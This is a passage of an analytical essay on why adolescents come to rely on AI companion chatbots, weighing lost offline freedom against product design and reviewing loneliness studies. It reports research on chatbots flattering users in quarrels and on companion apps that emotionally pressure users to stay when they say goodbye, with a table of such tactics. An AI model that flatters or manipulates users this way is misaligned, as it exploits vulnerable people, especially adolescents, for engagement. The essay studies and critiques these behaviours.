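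The comparison is weak evidence for or against the restriction account. The freedom rankings describe children who were 7 to 15 between 2010 and 2012 and are now adults, and parents may have changed their rules since. The Ipsos survey covers only four countries, so a single difference between them, such as how well chatbots work in the local language or how long young people wait to see a therapist, could explain their order. In France, 19% of those who used AI for personal matters said that a psychologist cost too much.

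Country averages can also be misleading even when every figure is accurate. Suppose that in country A one adolescent in five is confined, and that 40% of the confined ones use a companion, against 30% of the rest. In country B three in five are confined, but companions are less popular, with 20% of the confined using one, against 10% of the rest. In both countries, confined adolescents are more likely to use a companion. Yet average use is 32% in A (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30) and only 16% in B (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10), so the country with less freedom has half as much use. Statisticians call inferring what is true of individuals from averages like these the ecological fallacy. Only comparing adolescents within the same country can avoid it.

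### What the Covid lockdowns could show

The pandemic came close to being an experiment. In 2020 governments closed schools and youth clubs and told people to stay at home, regardless of adolescents' temperament or what their parents would normally allow. If losing freedom leads adolescents to turn to chatbots, their chatbot use should have risen.

No study of adolescents' chatbot use during the lockdowns appears to exist. In 2020, ChatGPT was not yet available, and far fewer adolescents than now had a convincing chatbot to turn to. *Loneliness in the Age of AI Companions* starts from the premise that the shock of the pandemic helped make young Canadians lonely, but the project's survey and workshops could not test this.

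In the American time diaries, time alone rose more among teenage boys than girls during the pandemic, and boys now use chatbots for companionship more than girls do. Time alone and companion use may be linked, but boys also use AI more for research, so the match may be a coincidence.

Lockdown was also an unusual restriction because it kept everyone's friends at home at once, closed schools as well as clubs, and came with fear of illness. An adolescent with strict parents today still sees classmates for six hours a day. A study of lockdown would therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary confinement, and finding no effect would be strong evidence against the restriction account.

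Researchers can still do such a study. School closures lasted much longer in some places than in others, and the children who were 10 or 11 at the time are now 16 or 17 and can use chatbots on their phones. If early confinement leaves adolescents more inclined to confide in a chatbot, those from places with long closures should rely on chatbots more than those of the same age from places with short ones.

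## How product design turns use into reliance

Whatever first leads an adolescent to a companion chatbot, its design affects how easily they can stop using it. Researchers have tested several features in randomised experiments, almost always with adults. For the other features, the evidence comes mostly from users' own written accounts.

### Constant availability and constant agreement

A chatbot replies at any hour and requires nothing in return, unlike friends, who sleep, get bored and have problems of their own. An adolescent can therefore turn to it whenever they feel low, and may stop trying anyone else. Of the 3,930 Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, 1,553 touched on this. One user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another described a panic attack on waking to find the site down, which is closer to reliance than to convenience.

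Availability probably matters most in the evening, when most adolescents aren't allowed out alone and have fewer alternatives to a chatbot. But nearly all chatbots, including ChatGPT and Character.AI, are always available, so this can't explain why users would rely on one more than another.

Chatbots also tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

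The researchers then had 800 people discuss one of their own real quarrels with a model set either to flatter them or not. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less inclined to make amends. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

Flattery could build reliance because users come back for approval, and because a quarrel they never repair leaves them with one fewer friend to turn to. Companies also train models partly on what users rate highly, so flattery that pleases users is likely to spread. The forum is a harsh standard of comparison, however, because strangers have little reason to spare anybody's feelings, and a teenager's best friend might well have taken the teenager's side too. The participants in the experiment also stated their intentions after a single conversation,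 which is weaker evidence than a record of who came back.

### Warmth and claims of feeling

Kim and colleagues ran one of the few design experiments that include adolescents. Through an online research platform, they recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose project group had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot used the first person, said it cared and promised always to be there. In the transparent version, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings, and it referred to what many students experience. The conversations were 175 and 179 words long, and in both the chatbot encouraged the student to raise the matter with the group.

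Among the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were less likely to pick the relational version (53.4%) and more likely to pick the transparent one (28.8%). These percentages exclude the 27 adolescents, about one in ten, who didn't want to talk to either. On five-point scales, adolescents felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83) and found it more human-like (4.03 against 3.30).

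Adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study may well have found the warm, relational chatbot somewhat more helpful than the transparent one, in which case a plainer chatbot would help them less. The researchers conclude that style changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot but not how helpful they find it, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. That conclusion is shaky because the relational version scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust (3.95 against 3.64), which the researchers count as a real difference.

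Adolescents who preferred the relational version had worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety. On scales with a norm of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, they scored 46.6 for family relationships and 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 51.9 and 44.9 for those who chose the transparent version. These gaps are moderate, at half a standard deviation or slightly more. Adolescents who preferred the relational version also had worse peer relationships than those who liked both versions. But no two groups differed significantly on social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness.

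The typical adolescent who preferred the warm chatbot had about average anxiety, with a score of 51.3. Those who chose the transparent version were unusually calm, but there were only about 35 of them. Most young adolescents seem to prefer warmth, and the preference is somewhat stronger among those with difficulties at home. Kim and colleagues did not measure reliance, and reading a transcript once is very different from talking to a chatbot every night.

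Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to measuring reliance, but in adults. They altered the inner workings of one AI model to create five versions that varied in friendliness. The warmest joked, claimed experiences of its own and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

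Averaged over the month, people who had a warm version were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who had a cold one, and felt about 10 points better understood. People at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to how people can keep wanting something they like less and less. But the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at the end of a routine.

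Moderately warm versions of the test model scored highest for both appeal and attachment, ahead of the warmest version, and general-purpose chatbots are moving toward that level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was already about a quarter of the way from their test model's ordinary manner to its warmest version.

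Some chatbots also behave as if they need the user. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people then want to look after the companion as well as take comfort from it. Leaving would mean losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be suffering. One Reddit user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real.

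### Memory and role-play characters

A chatbot that can refer back to an adolescent's exams, crush and last bad day gives them a reason not to start again elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues tested memory by letting only some of their models draw on earlier conversations, and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the models. On Reddit, by contrast, users treat the loss of a chatbot's memories as a serious blow. Some copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same characters. One thought that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion.

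These findings are compatible if memory mainly makes a companion harder to leave. It may make any one conversation only slightly more enjoyable, but after a year a user would have a shared history to lose. Four weeks of short conversations may be too little time for that history to develop.

Role-play characters let users choose the kind of person missing from their lives. One user in the Reddit posts wrote that maternal characters made them feel cared for, and another found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to tell someone directly. A role-play also has no set ending, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. Some users reported confusing events in their chats with events in their lives, or noticed their personality becoming more like that of the character they played.

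The same feature helped other users deal with people. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Nobody has measured how often role-play leads to an offline conversation rather than replacing one, and the answer may depend on whether the user has someone offline to talk to.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

The clearest experimental evidence concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

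They then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to this farewell put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

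In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42 chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent a goodbye. They were randomly assigned to receive either a polite farewell or one of five pressuring messages taken from the audit. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 adults with an average age of 46 read one such exchange and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

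| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
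| Plea not to leave, because the chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five pressuring messages kept people longer than a polite farewell. The headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement makes the effect sound larger than it is, because hardly anyone who received a polite farewell wrote again. The most effective message kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained why the hint kept people talking, and anger explained why some people replied to the other messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Guilt explained none of the effect, which counts against the theory that users stay out of care for a needy chatbot, although 15 minutes gave them little time to grow attached to one.

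The hint kept people longest and annoyed them least, so a company that tracked only complaints would have no reason to drop it. It worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, which suggests it doesn't depend on an established bond.

These experiments included no adolescents. De Freitas suggests that they may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control, but this is a prediction. Delays of a minute and a half would amount to reliance only if they added up over hundreds of goodbyes or turned an intended ending into another hour of chat, and an experiment with one goodbye per person can't show whether they do. The audit also doesn't establish that companies plan these replies. Character.AI lets users create characters, so a clingy reply may come from the character's script.

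### Pricing and engagement targets

Companies that rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising gain when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues found advertising in PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, and paid extras in every app except Flourish. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which commits to a social purpose as well as to profit. It was also the only app that did not pressure users when they said goodbye, which fits the view that revenue drives design.

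One app is weak evidence, though, and Flourish differs from the others in purpose as well as finances. Among the three apps that both carry advertising and sell extras, the share of goodbyes in which the app pressured the user to stay ranged from 13.5% to 59%. A company's business model may give it a reason to hold on to users, but the company evidently still has a good deal of choice.

Pricing can also make money from users' attachment. One Reddit user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another considered spending money they didn't have. Adolescents with little money of their own are more likely to spend time than money on a companion.

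### What teenagers write about trying to stop

The most direct accounts of adolescent reliance come from Drexel University. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, searched Reddit's Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". They used a language model to pick out posts whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts from January 2023 to April 2025, which they compared with a standard list of signs of behavioural addiction, such as withdrawal and relapse. Among the things the posts described were:

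- frustration at being unable to cut down (60 posts, or 19%)
- a strong attachment to a character (43 posts, or 14%)
- putting Character.AI before everything else (40 posts, or 13%)
- using a character to replace a missing human attachment (25 posts, or 8%)
- damaged friendships or growing isolation (24 posts, or 8%)
- quitting and then going back (15 posts, or 5%)

Some teenagers' posts describe reliance on the app and not just frequent use. Some described deleting and reinstalling it many times, often when they felt low. One had spent 89 hours on screen in a week, and others had given up drawing or skipped classes.

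The percentages are a poor guide to how common such problems are. The researchers searched for posts that used the vocabulary of addiction, so they mostly found people in difficulty. Teenagers who chat happily for 20 minutes a day seldom write about it. The figures could also be too low for the group they describe, because a teenager who had relapsed might not mention it. Drexel University's headline for the study, *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, implies a trend, but posts chosen this way can't show one.

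The larger collection draws its 3,930 posts from more forums (260), but the posters' ages are less certain. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to identify posts that were probably by teenagers, and in a test the model missed about a quarter of such posts. Both studies cover only people who write publicly about their chatbots in English.

Loneliness appears less often in the Character.AI posts than one would expect if a lack of offline social space were driving reliance. Only 24 of the 318 posts gave loneliness or isolation as a reason for starting, compared with 39 that mentioned coping with stress or escaping from problems. Nobody had asked the writers why they started, so many gave no reason. The study had no category for being kept at home or having nowhere to go.

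### The case for the design account

The best argument for the design account is that the same lonely adolescent fares differently with a different product design. Suppose a 14-year-old with nobody to talk to opens a chatbot app at night. In one version, the chatbot listens, reminds her that it is a program, suggests that she speak to someone at school and wishes her goodnight when she leaves. In another, it tells her that it understands her better than her classmates do and agrees that they are to blame. When she says goodnight, it says there is something it has been meaning to tell her. Her loneliness and her parents' rules are the same in both cases, so any difference in how she is doing a year later comes from the product.

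The experiments support parts of this argument. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot, which should spread lonely and sociable people evenly, so the extra sadness at parting came from the chatbot's manner. In Kim and colleagues' study, the same adolescents rated both styles and felt closer to one than the other. De Freitas and colleagues altered how long people stayed by changing a single message. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of flattery barely changed after accounting for people's personality, background and attitude to AI, which suggests that fragile users aren't the only ones who respond.

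Comparisons between real products support the same conclusion, though less strongly. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. But people who want a partner are more likely to choose Replika, so part of the gap reflects who uses each product, and without random assignment it is hard to tell how much.

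Product design could also be the better target for action, even if lost freedom explained just as much of the problem. A company can change how its chatbot answers millions of adolescents in one update, whereas youth clubs take years to build and parents' habits change slowly.

Common Sense Media holds that no one under 18 should use companion chatbots. Nina Vasan calls for stronger safeguards first, which leaves room for a safer product, and the experiments fit her position more closely. If the danger lies in particular features, a companion without them might be acceptable. Flourish's goodbyes and Kim and colleagues' transparent chatbot suggest that developers can remove at least some of those features.

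There is still a case for a flat age limit, because parents can't easily tell which features an app has, and a company can restore a removed feature overnight. Some harms also have little to do with reliance. One user in the Reddit posts described a chatbot that continued sexual role-play after the user had disclosed being underage. But a limit on companion products would miss most adolescent use, which is of general-purpose chatbots, and these are also becoming warmer. A rule on particular behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, would cover both kinds of product.

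### Why most users do not become reliant

Design alone is not enough to create reliance, since most people who use the same product don't come to rely on it. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 13% of American teenagers used companions daily. They made up a quarter of regular users, and even daily use need not be reliance. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many users over time. Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support* reports that, among Reddit users in general, most treat AI as an addition to therapy rather than a substitute.

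Something about the user or the setting must therefore matter too. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers a rough measure of this because it also randomly assigned what people talked about. Discussing personal and emotional matters rather than British politics raised reliance scores by 8.6 points, about three times the 2.7-point increase from talking to a warm model rather than a cold one.

That comparison needs care because the study's reliance score included acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, which naturally happen more with personal problems than with politics. Companies also influence what users discuss, since advertising an app as a friend encourages them to confide in it. But it is reasonable to think that an adolescent with nobody else to confide in will bring more personal matters to a chatbot, whatever its style.

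A product can be harmful even if most users come to no harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of users are lonely, and that 5% of lonely users and 1% of the others become reliant on a plain chatbot, compared with 15% and 2% on a stickier one. Total reliance would be 1.8% with the plain chatbot (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) and 4.6% with the stickier one (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2). Both sides could then be right, because more than 95% of users would avoid reliance with either chatbot, but the stickier one would triple the risk for lonely users.

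In this example, switching 100 lonely users from the sticky chatbot to the plain one would prevent 10 cases of reliance. Ending their loneliness but leaving them the sticky chatbot would prevent 13. These add up to 23, more than the 15 cases there were to prevent, because some people would avoid reliance with either change alone.

No experiment has tested whether adolescents' circumstances and product design combine in this way. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents with poorer family relationships liked the warm style more, but that doesn't mean the style has a larger effect on them. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked about equally well on different kinds of people, which counts against a strong interaction between personal traits and design, at least for adults in a single conversation. A proper test would assign lonely and sociable adolescents to different versions of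 a chatbot for several months, but an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to let researchers give lonely adolescents the version they expect to be harmful.

Teenagers describe cutting down on Character.AI after changes in their own lives and after changes to the product. In 18 of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected from its forum, use fell after the writer made friends, started a relationship or found other priorities. In 17, it fell because the company had tightened its filters and the conversations had become dull. Six posts mentioned trying similar sites out of dissatisfaction with Character.AI, so making one product less absorbing doesn't always remove the desire for a similar one.

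## Whether companion use deepens isolation in turn

Adolescents who use chatbots for company are lonelier, on average, than those who don't. This gap could arise because chatbot use makes people lonelier, even in a town with plenty of youth clubs and relaxed parents, though defenders of the restriction account take it as a sign that loneliness leads adolescents to chatbots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of adolescents are lonely, that lonely and sociable ones are equally likely to take up chatbots, and that a year of heavy use makes a tenth of the sociable ones lonely. After that year, 28% of heavy users would be lonely (20 + 0.1 × 80), compared with 20% of everyone else, even though nobody had lost any freedom.

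Researchers have three main hypotheses about how chatbots affect their users' social lives. The displacement hypothesis is that time and effort given to a chatbot replace time with people, leaving users lonelier. The relief hypothesis is that talking to a chatbot eases loneliness for a while. The practice hypothesis is that people try out conversations on a chatbot and then find it easier to talk to each other. All three could be true of the same person, who might feel less lonely after a chat, lose touch with a friend over several months, and still use the chatbot to work out how to apologise. De Freitas suggests that displacement can also happen when users give a needy-seeming chatbot the concern they would otherwise give to a friend.

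### The main studies

The best evidence on cause comes from studies that follow people over time or randomly assign them a chatbot, and the main ones enrolled adults. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, gave all participants ChatGPT but varied how they used it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed people four times in a year without intervening in their behavior.

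A Stanford-led team surveyed Character.AI users once for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and twice, about a year apart, for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Adults taking part | Length | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 21 days | Replika or word games, at least 10 minutes a day | No difference in loneliness or social health |
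| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Nine ways of using ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | No difference between the nine, but people who used it longer ended up lonelier |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149, of whom 979 answered every survey | 12 months | The same people's chatbot use and loneliness at successive surveys | Loneliness predicted more use; use predicted more loneliness on one of two measures |
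| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 1,131 | One survey | Companionship as the main use, or another use | Lower wellbeing among companionship users |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,182, of whom 439 returned | About 12 months | Use and wellbeing at the start and end | Lower wellbeing among those who kept up heavy or personal use |

### Relief that does not build up

Chatbots seem to ease loneliness in the short run. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2024), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using an AI assistant built for tasks. People benefited mainly because they felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot held a conversation. When participants used the companion daily for a week, they felt better after each session, but the gains did not accumulate.

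A stranger is a modest standard of comparison, since an adolescent who turns to a chatbot is more likely to give up a friend's company than a stranger's. Even a stranger can reduce loneliness more than a chatbot over a longer period. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a trial in which the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, Folk's co-author, and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with a randomly chosen student, or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

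De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The meeting may have given the human pairs an advantage, but it can't explain why the chatbot did no better than the journal. Poor memory on the chatbot's part might, although Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to how much people liked a chatbot over four weeks. Timing probably explains more of the disagreement between the two sets of results. Metko, who summarised the trial for the newsletter BrainPost, concludes that AI may suit people who need a quick lift in mood, while human relationships do more to reduce loneliness over the long term.

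The most encouraging evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from a six-week trial that De Freitas helped run with college students. Students given a companion app became less lonely than those given nothing, and felt more connected to their university. However, any new activity might have helped more than nothing, because people who know they are getting help often expect to feel better. The app was also built to improve wellbeing, so the result may not apply to apps built to hold users' attention.

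Companion use could deepen isolation if the relief of talking to a chatbot means people no longer feel like calling a friend. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign of this. After a week, the Replika group had a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. The chatbot evidently didn't reduce people's desire for company, although it may have increased a desire it couldn't satisfy.

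Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that chatbots are like potato chips, which are worth eating when a hungry person has nothing else but shouldn't replace proper meals. The comparison summarizes the evidence on relief well, but a study of a single conversation can't show whether people let chatbots replace friends.

### Three or four weeks of daily use

Guingrich and Graziano registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They found no effect on loneliness or social health, which is the best evidence that a companion has little effect on people who are told to use one. But with 78 people in the Replika group and 77 in the word-game group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, a moderate effect. It could easily have missed a smaller harm or benefit.

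The trial is also mild evidence against the idea that companions are inherently hard to stop using. According to De Freitas, a survey four weeks after the trial ended showed that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companions.

Fang and colleagues had far more participants, but no group that went without a chatbot. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. In the first version of the paper, they reported that voice left people slightly less lonely than text did. In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they found no significant effect of any assigned condition.

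Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. The study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it can't establish whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused these changes.

People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be more emotionally dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.10). The links to socialising less (−0.05) and being lonelier (0.03) were weaker. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so these links don't just reflect lonely people talking more. But the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Someone who quarrelled with a partner in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT more and also finish the month lonelier, whether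 or not the chatbot had any effect.

### A year of ordinary use

Folk and Dunn offer the clearest evidence that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose use had risen tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time, for advice on life decisions, regular conversation or company.

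The evidence that chatbot use increases isolation is weaker than the evidence that isolation increases chatbot use. Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people went on to use chatbots more, whether they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation or a broader measure of social connection. But chatbot use predicted greater isolation only on the single question. Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a stable part of how people see themselves, which four months of chatbot use would hardly change. She may be right, but one would expect the same pattern if chatbot use had no real effect and one of the two tests came out positive by chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

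Participants also reported major life events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, and Hedrih reports that chatbot use did not rise afterward. Moving house cuts people off from their friends somewhat as a strict parent or a closed club does, so under the restriction account, some rise should have followed. Few people move in any four-month period, though, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

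There is one hint that isolation increases companion use. Guingrich and Graziano cite a report that Replika's user base grew by 35% during the pandemic. But an app can grow for many reasons, and the figure isn't compared with growth in a year when people could go out.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used statistical matching to compare companion users with similar people and tracked how both groups' writing changed. After they started using a companion, users expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts, but also wrote more about relationships with other people. Matching can only remove differences that researchers have recorded, so these changes may partly reflect people starting to use a companion just as their lives were getting worse.

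Users often report the opposite. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the top posts in a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI, and members described less loneliness as one of the main benefits. Popular posts in a community of enthusiasts are likely to be favourable, and members who had given up on their AI partners would have little reason to post. The gap between the two studies is still a reason for caution about self-reports, because a person can feel comforted every evening and become more isolated over the same months.

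### Character.AI users and their human ties

In the first Stanford study, published in Nature Human Behaviour, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not observe whether anyone's loneliness got worse. Their wellbeing score averages six questions, only one of which is about loneliness. The study therefore doesn't show what the university's title for its publicity claims, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

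Among the Character.AI users studied, those who used it more intensively had higher wellbeing overall (a coefficient of 0.27). But those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (−0.48), and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or told it more about themselves. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main purpose, although 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". An unhappy person might seek a companion, use it heavily and confide in it, so this pattern could arise without the chatbot doing any harm.

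Zhang and colleagues also asked how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were slightly more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship, and they confided in it more. This fits social compensation.

If chatbots compensated well for missing friends, companionship use should have gone with better wellbeing among people with few ties, or at least with a smaller deficit. The researchers found no such difference, and a formal test showed that any difference was too small to matter by the standard they had set. The link between companionship use and low wellbeing was also no worse for people with few ties, although the university's headline seems to claim that it was.

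The link between intensity of use and wellbeing did depend on people's social ties. Zhang and colleagues report that having a large circle of friends and relatives was less strongly linked to wellbeing among heavy users, and suggest that chatbots may weaken the benefits of human relationships. The same coefficients also imply that intensive use was more strongly linked to higher wellbeing among people with a small circle (about 0.36, for someone one standard deviation below average) than among people with a large one (about 0.14). Heavy use might be reducing the benefits of friendship or helping people with few social ties, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

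The later study followed people for a year, but it provides less evidence about change over time than its length suggests. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start still tended to do so a year later, and used it more for companionship. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described them in ways that suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. But 108 people, about a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up, had stopped using chatbots.

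Use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, but it had a tiny indirect link to lower wellbeing through continued use. By this route, someone whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense than average ended the year about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing.

In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, displacement of in-person time would account for only about a quarter of the link between companion use and lower wellbeing, although they consider it the main explanation. They base that view on two findings: heavier users spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Intensity of use at follow-up had an association of −0.02 with wellbeing through in-person time and another −0.06 that in-person time did not explain. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, so the true value could be near zero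 and displacement's share could be higher.

The more serious problem is that the researchers measured in-person time only at the end. Chatbots may have replaced time with other people, or people may have turned to chatbots because they had less of that time, as the restriction account predicts. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to measure in-person time in the first survey as well. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned initially had lower wellbeing and lighter use than those who did not, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

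### Practice for talking to people

The best evidence that talking to an AI can serve as practice for real conversations comes from an experiment by Dunn's group, described by the Association for Psychological Science. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then half prepared for it with an AI and the others had an unrelated exchange with one. Those who had rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation. The AI's tendency to be supportive did not affect how they rated that conversation, although it could have set them up for disappointment.

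However, rehearsing one conversation is very different from having a chatbot as a friend. The user in this experiment had a particular person in mind and a reason to stop after the rehearsal. Rehearsing is less useful to an adolescent who has nobody to talk to.

Guingrich and Graziano studied whether using a companion affects people's relationships with others. The more human people thought Replika was, the more they believed it had improved their dealings with friends and family (a correlation of 0.71 by day 21). Their scores on a separate scale of social health did not show a matching improvement, so either the benefit was too small to detect in three weeks or people were wrong about it. The researchers describe these humanlike perceptions as a possible concern, although the people who saw the chatbot as most human reported the best effects.

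According to De Freitas, Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of American teenagers found that 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions, and a third had chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation. Those conversations displaced human contact only if the teenagers would otherwise have talked to a friend, and some may have told nobody.

### Dose, kind of use and starting loneliness

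These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied very different amounts of use. Ten minutes a day, or 70 minutes a week, could easily come out of time spent scrolling. Chatbot use would have to take hours to displace time with other people, and none of the trials required that much. The trials are good evidence that light daily use is harmless for most adults, but they provide almost no evidence about people like the teenager who wrote on Reddit of spending 89 hours on screen in a week.

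People's reasons for using a chatbot seem to matter more than what they talk about with it. Fang and colleagues assigned people personal topics of the kind a companion app invites, and their revised results showed no significant effect on loneliness. Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people who chose a chatbot for companionship. The simplest explanation is that people who make this choice already differ from others in ways that random assignment evens out. But long-term use could also have effects that don't appear within four weeks, so the contrast is evidence for this selection effect but doesn't prove it.

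In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness at the start predicted later loneliness far more strongly (coefficient 0.88) than daily time with ChatGPT did (0.03). People who seek out companions are often lonely already. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. In that survey, 30 students volunteered that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Replika may have helped these students a great deal even if its average effect was zero, and averages from a trial of mostly healthy adults would not show that benefit. Dunn considers it an open and urgent question whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

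For adults, the evidence best supports short-lived relief, some use as practice, and a weak link between heavy social use of chatbots and more isolation later. Part of that link probably exists because lonely people use chatbots more, since both of Folk and Dunn's measures show a relationship in that direction.

### Why adolescents may differ

The participants in these trials and follow-up studies were adults, with an average age of about 40 in two of the largest. The group closest to adolescents was university students, most of whom can go out when they like.

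Adolescents could be more vulnerable because they are still learning how to make friends and settle quarrels. A 13-year-old who spends a winter talking to a chatbot may miss the months in which classmates form their groups, while a 40-year-old who does the same probably still has old friends to return to. Adolescents may also find it harder to stop using companions, as De Freitas predicts.

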